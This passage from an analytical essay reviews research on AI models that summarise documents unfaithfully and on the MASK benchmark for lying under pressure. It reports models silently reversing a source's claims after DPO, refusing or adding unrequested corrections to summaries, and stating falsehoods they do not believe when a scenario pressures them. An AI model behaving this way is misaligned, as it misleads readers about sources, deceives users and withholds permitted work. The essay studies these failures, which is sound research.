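| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four models, and the final stage did little to reduce it. The kind of failure also changed. The Tülu 3 70B model silently reversed the source's claim in 6.2% of its summaries of safety-related documents after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. If it did this with the vaccine document, the summary would say that a large study had found no change to human DNA. A reader who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt it, so it is a convincing false answer about what the document says, even though the statement about vaccines is true.

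Asking models to reason step by step first often made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. With this reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 10.3% of opposing documents, and its faithfulness to confirming ones fell to 42.4%. In most of its reasoning about opposing documents, it argued that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. Part of this effect may come from the artificial templates, since a document presented as a landmark study that names no real study might well look suspicious.

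The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real health-misinformation posts. With the ordinary prompt, 37 to 46% of summaries were unfaithful, but only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, for instance by writing that the author "claims" something. That is a normal way to summarise a stranger's post, so these rates probably overstate the problem. The rarity of silent reversals here also suggests that high rates of them depend on documents that state a false claim with great authority.

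### Why an open disclaimer matters

A summary of the vaccine document could report the study's conclusion and note that it contradicts established evidence. Readers would learn what the document says without mistaking its claim for fact. If a model can write such a summary, safety and faithfulness don't really conflict here, and a reward that favours silently reversing the conclusion is flawed.

Some models do write such notes. Gemma 3 27B reported the claim with a disclaimer in 24.4% of its summaries of safety-related documents. The smaller Gemma 3 12B also relied on disclaimers, as the researchers found by accident when they added an instruction to report only what the document states, without any knowledge, opinion or judgement. On documents about social stereotypes, the disclaimers disappeared and the model's faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Forbidding open disagreement made covert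 or otherwise unfaithful summaries more common. The same instruction made most of the other models more faithful, and raised GPT-4o's faithfulness from 78.6% to 96.1% across all opposing documents.

Zahraei and colleagues' counts for Tülu 3 don't support their claim that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. On safety-related documents, the 70B model wrote no disclaimers even after SFT, and its hedging rose slightly during DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%. DPO replaced plain faithful summaries with silent reversals. The evidence for a reward flaw is therefore that DPO moved the model towards a response that fails the reader when a better one was possible. It is still unknown whether the preference data ranks reversals above disclaimers, because the researchers tested a reward model with only one kind of faithful response per document.

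A developer might reply that a model should sometimes decline to repeat dangerous claims. People can circulate a one-sentence summary without its source, and one such as "a large study confirmed that infants sleep safest on their stomachs" could lead to a death. If the developer ranks preventing this above completing the task, a refusal is the intended behaviour. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do. They limit their criticism to requests to report what a source says, and to changes the reader can't see.

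Their headline measure goes beyond that limit. It counts refusals as unfaithful, along with summaries that report the claim and then add a correction beginning with "However". Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest gap, but on safety-related documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. On false mathematical and factual claims, 23.4% of its summaries added a correction. Users may find refusals and corrections annoying, but they can see what happened and go back to the source. Tülu 3 70B has a similar gap after DPO, but its summaries are much more misleading.

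The case for intervention doesn't justify silently reversing a false claim in a summary, because hiding the claim makes it harder to deal with. A content moderator who uses summaries to find vaccine misinformation would see a reassuring sentence and pass over the document. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's account would miss the patient's mistaken belief.

### Whether the preference data caused the reversals

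Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs used in DPO mark a faithful summary of an objectionable claim as the rejected response, because repeating the claim seems harmful. DPO would then teach the model to avoid such summaries. The gap grows at the DPO stage, which is consistent with this explanation, but the new data in DPO covers much besides safety, so the growth may have other causes.

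To test the role of safety data, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu 3 recipe on both the full data and a filtered version. To filter the data, they used a language model to detect safety behaviour in the training responses, such as refusals, warnings or moral objections, and kept only the examples it confidently classified as free of such behaviour. They then repeated some of these examples to restore the dataset to its original size.

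| Training data | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11.5 |

The filter clearly removed important data, because the model's average score on safety tests after DPO was 48.4, down from 80.1 with the full data. But DPO still added 11.5 points to the faithfulness gap, 95% of what it had added with the full data. If pairs that penalize faithful summaries for safety reasons were the main cause of that growth, most of it should have disappeared.

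The effect varied by kind of document, which the overall figure doesn't show. Removing the safety examples made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents, as one would expect, but slightly less faithful on mathematics and facts. For scale, the released Tülu 3 8B model had a gap of 52.4 points on safety-related documents after DPO, though the two training runs aren't directly comparable.

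Most of the growth seems to come from something else in the preference data, possibly a general preference for true statements. If so, judges who reward accuracy would favor summaries that quietly correct a document's false claims over summaries that report them faithfully, and the model would learn to correct documents it should only report. This would still be a reward flaw, but it would come more from truthfulness training than from safety training.

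Scores from a reward model released with Tülu 3 partly fit this idea. Zahraei and colleagues used fixed templates to write one faithful and one unfaithful response to each document, in two output formats. The reward model preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety-related claims, but tended to prefer the unfaithful one on false factual claims. On safety-related claims, the average reward was higher for faithful responses than for silent changes, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward model does not simply reward such changes.

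However, that result depends on the wording of the responses. When the researchers used summaries that models had actually written, the reward model no longer scored faithful safety summaries higher. It scored unfaithful ones slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that these unfaithful summaries were fluent corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality. In a further check on outputs from successive DPO steps, the reward model scored unfaithful safety summaries higher at every step for both OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, although the difference for Tülu 3 was statistically significant at only four of the ten steps.

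The researchers also changed the preferences directly by rerunning the DPO stage on Tülu 3 8B with pairs in which the chosen response was the faithful summary of an opposing document. This reduced the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. The result is good evidence that preference pairs can control the behaviour, but the original pairs may not have caused the gap, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The new pairs also closely resembled the test. Counting how often the original pairs reject a faithful summary of a false claim would test the proposed explanation more directly.

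### Instructions that lead a model to assert what it does not believe

In the reversed summaries, the user wants to know what a document says, but the model states what it would normally say about the subject. In the opposite failure, an instruction leads the model to assert something it would normally deny. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to make a false statement without telling it outright to lie. In some, the system prompt supplies private facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. Others ask the model to supply convenient statistics or finish a draft that already contains falsehoods.

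The researchers separate honesty from accuracy by asking about the same fact in two ways. They first put a neutral question to the model three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as its belief $B$. They then compare $B$ with the statement $S$ that the model makes under pressure. The model lies if $S\neq B$, and it is inaccurate if $B$ differs from the truth. Take the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%:

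| Answer to the neutral question | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | yes | yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | no | yes |
| 9% | 9% | yes | no |
| 9% | 11.4% | no | no |

The second and third rows both end in a false statement, so a test of the statement's truth alone would not distinguish them. Better knowledge could correct only the third. In the last row, the model is lying even though its statement is true.

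Of ten leading models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest scenarios (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63.0%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6%, and in the rest it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. These models knew most of the facts, with accuracy of 82.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 72.5% for Grok 2. Both would have looked fairly truthful on an older kind of test that asks for facts without any pressure.

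Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (0.60). Small models more often lack a consistent belief, and without one they can't lie by this definition. Excluding those cases weakened the correlation with lying, and it disappeared when a model was also counted as lying if it lied at least once in ten attempts. The safer conclusion is that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

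Two checks give the measurement some support. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside the scenario, whether its last reply had been truthful, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. As in the marketplace study, the model's belief is still inferred only from its answers to other prompts, although the repeated questions make a chance result less likely.

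Each model faced the pressure and the neutral question without retraining in between, so the scenario must account for the change in its answer. The benchmark doesn't show which stage of training made the models so ready to comply. Adding an instruction to be honest reduced lying by 12.2 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 8.8 in the 13B version, but both models still lied often. Ren and colleagues also had models choose between described outcomes, such as admitting a costly mistake or falsifying a report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less in the benchmark, as one would expect if honesty had more weight relative to their other goals.

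The two failures call for opposite adjustments to such a weight. Rewarding obedience more would make summaries more faithful, but would also make models readier to tell an operator's false story. Rewarding true statements more would do the reverse. What matters is whether the user wants the model to report a claim or to vouch for it, and a single weight applied to every prompt can't take that into account. Scores for models that appear in both studies hint at the trade-off:

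| Model | Lied under pressure | Faithfulness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.5% | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.7, then 4.6) | 26.6% | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 7.2 |

In the first four rows, models that lied less had larger gaps. The comparison is rough, because the Claude versions are about a year apart and the summary study didn't record exact versions for the commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't fit the pattern, with low figures on both measures. Its low rate of lying may partly be due to limited knowledge, since its accuracy was only 62.0%, but that wouldn't explain why it summarised 89.9% of the opposing documents faithfully.
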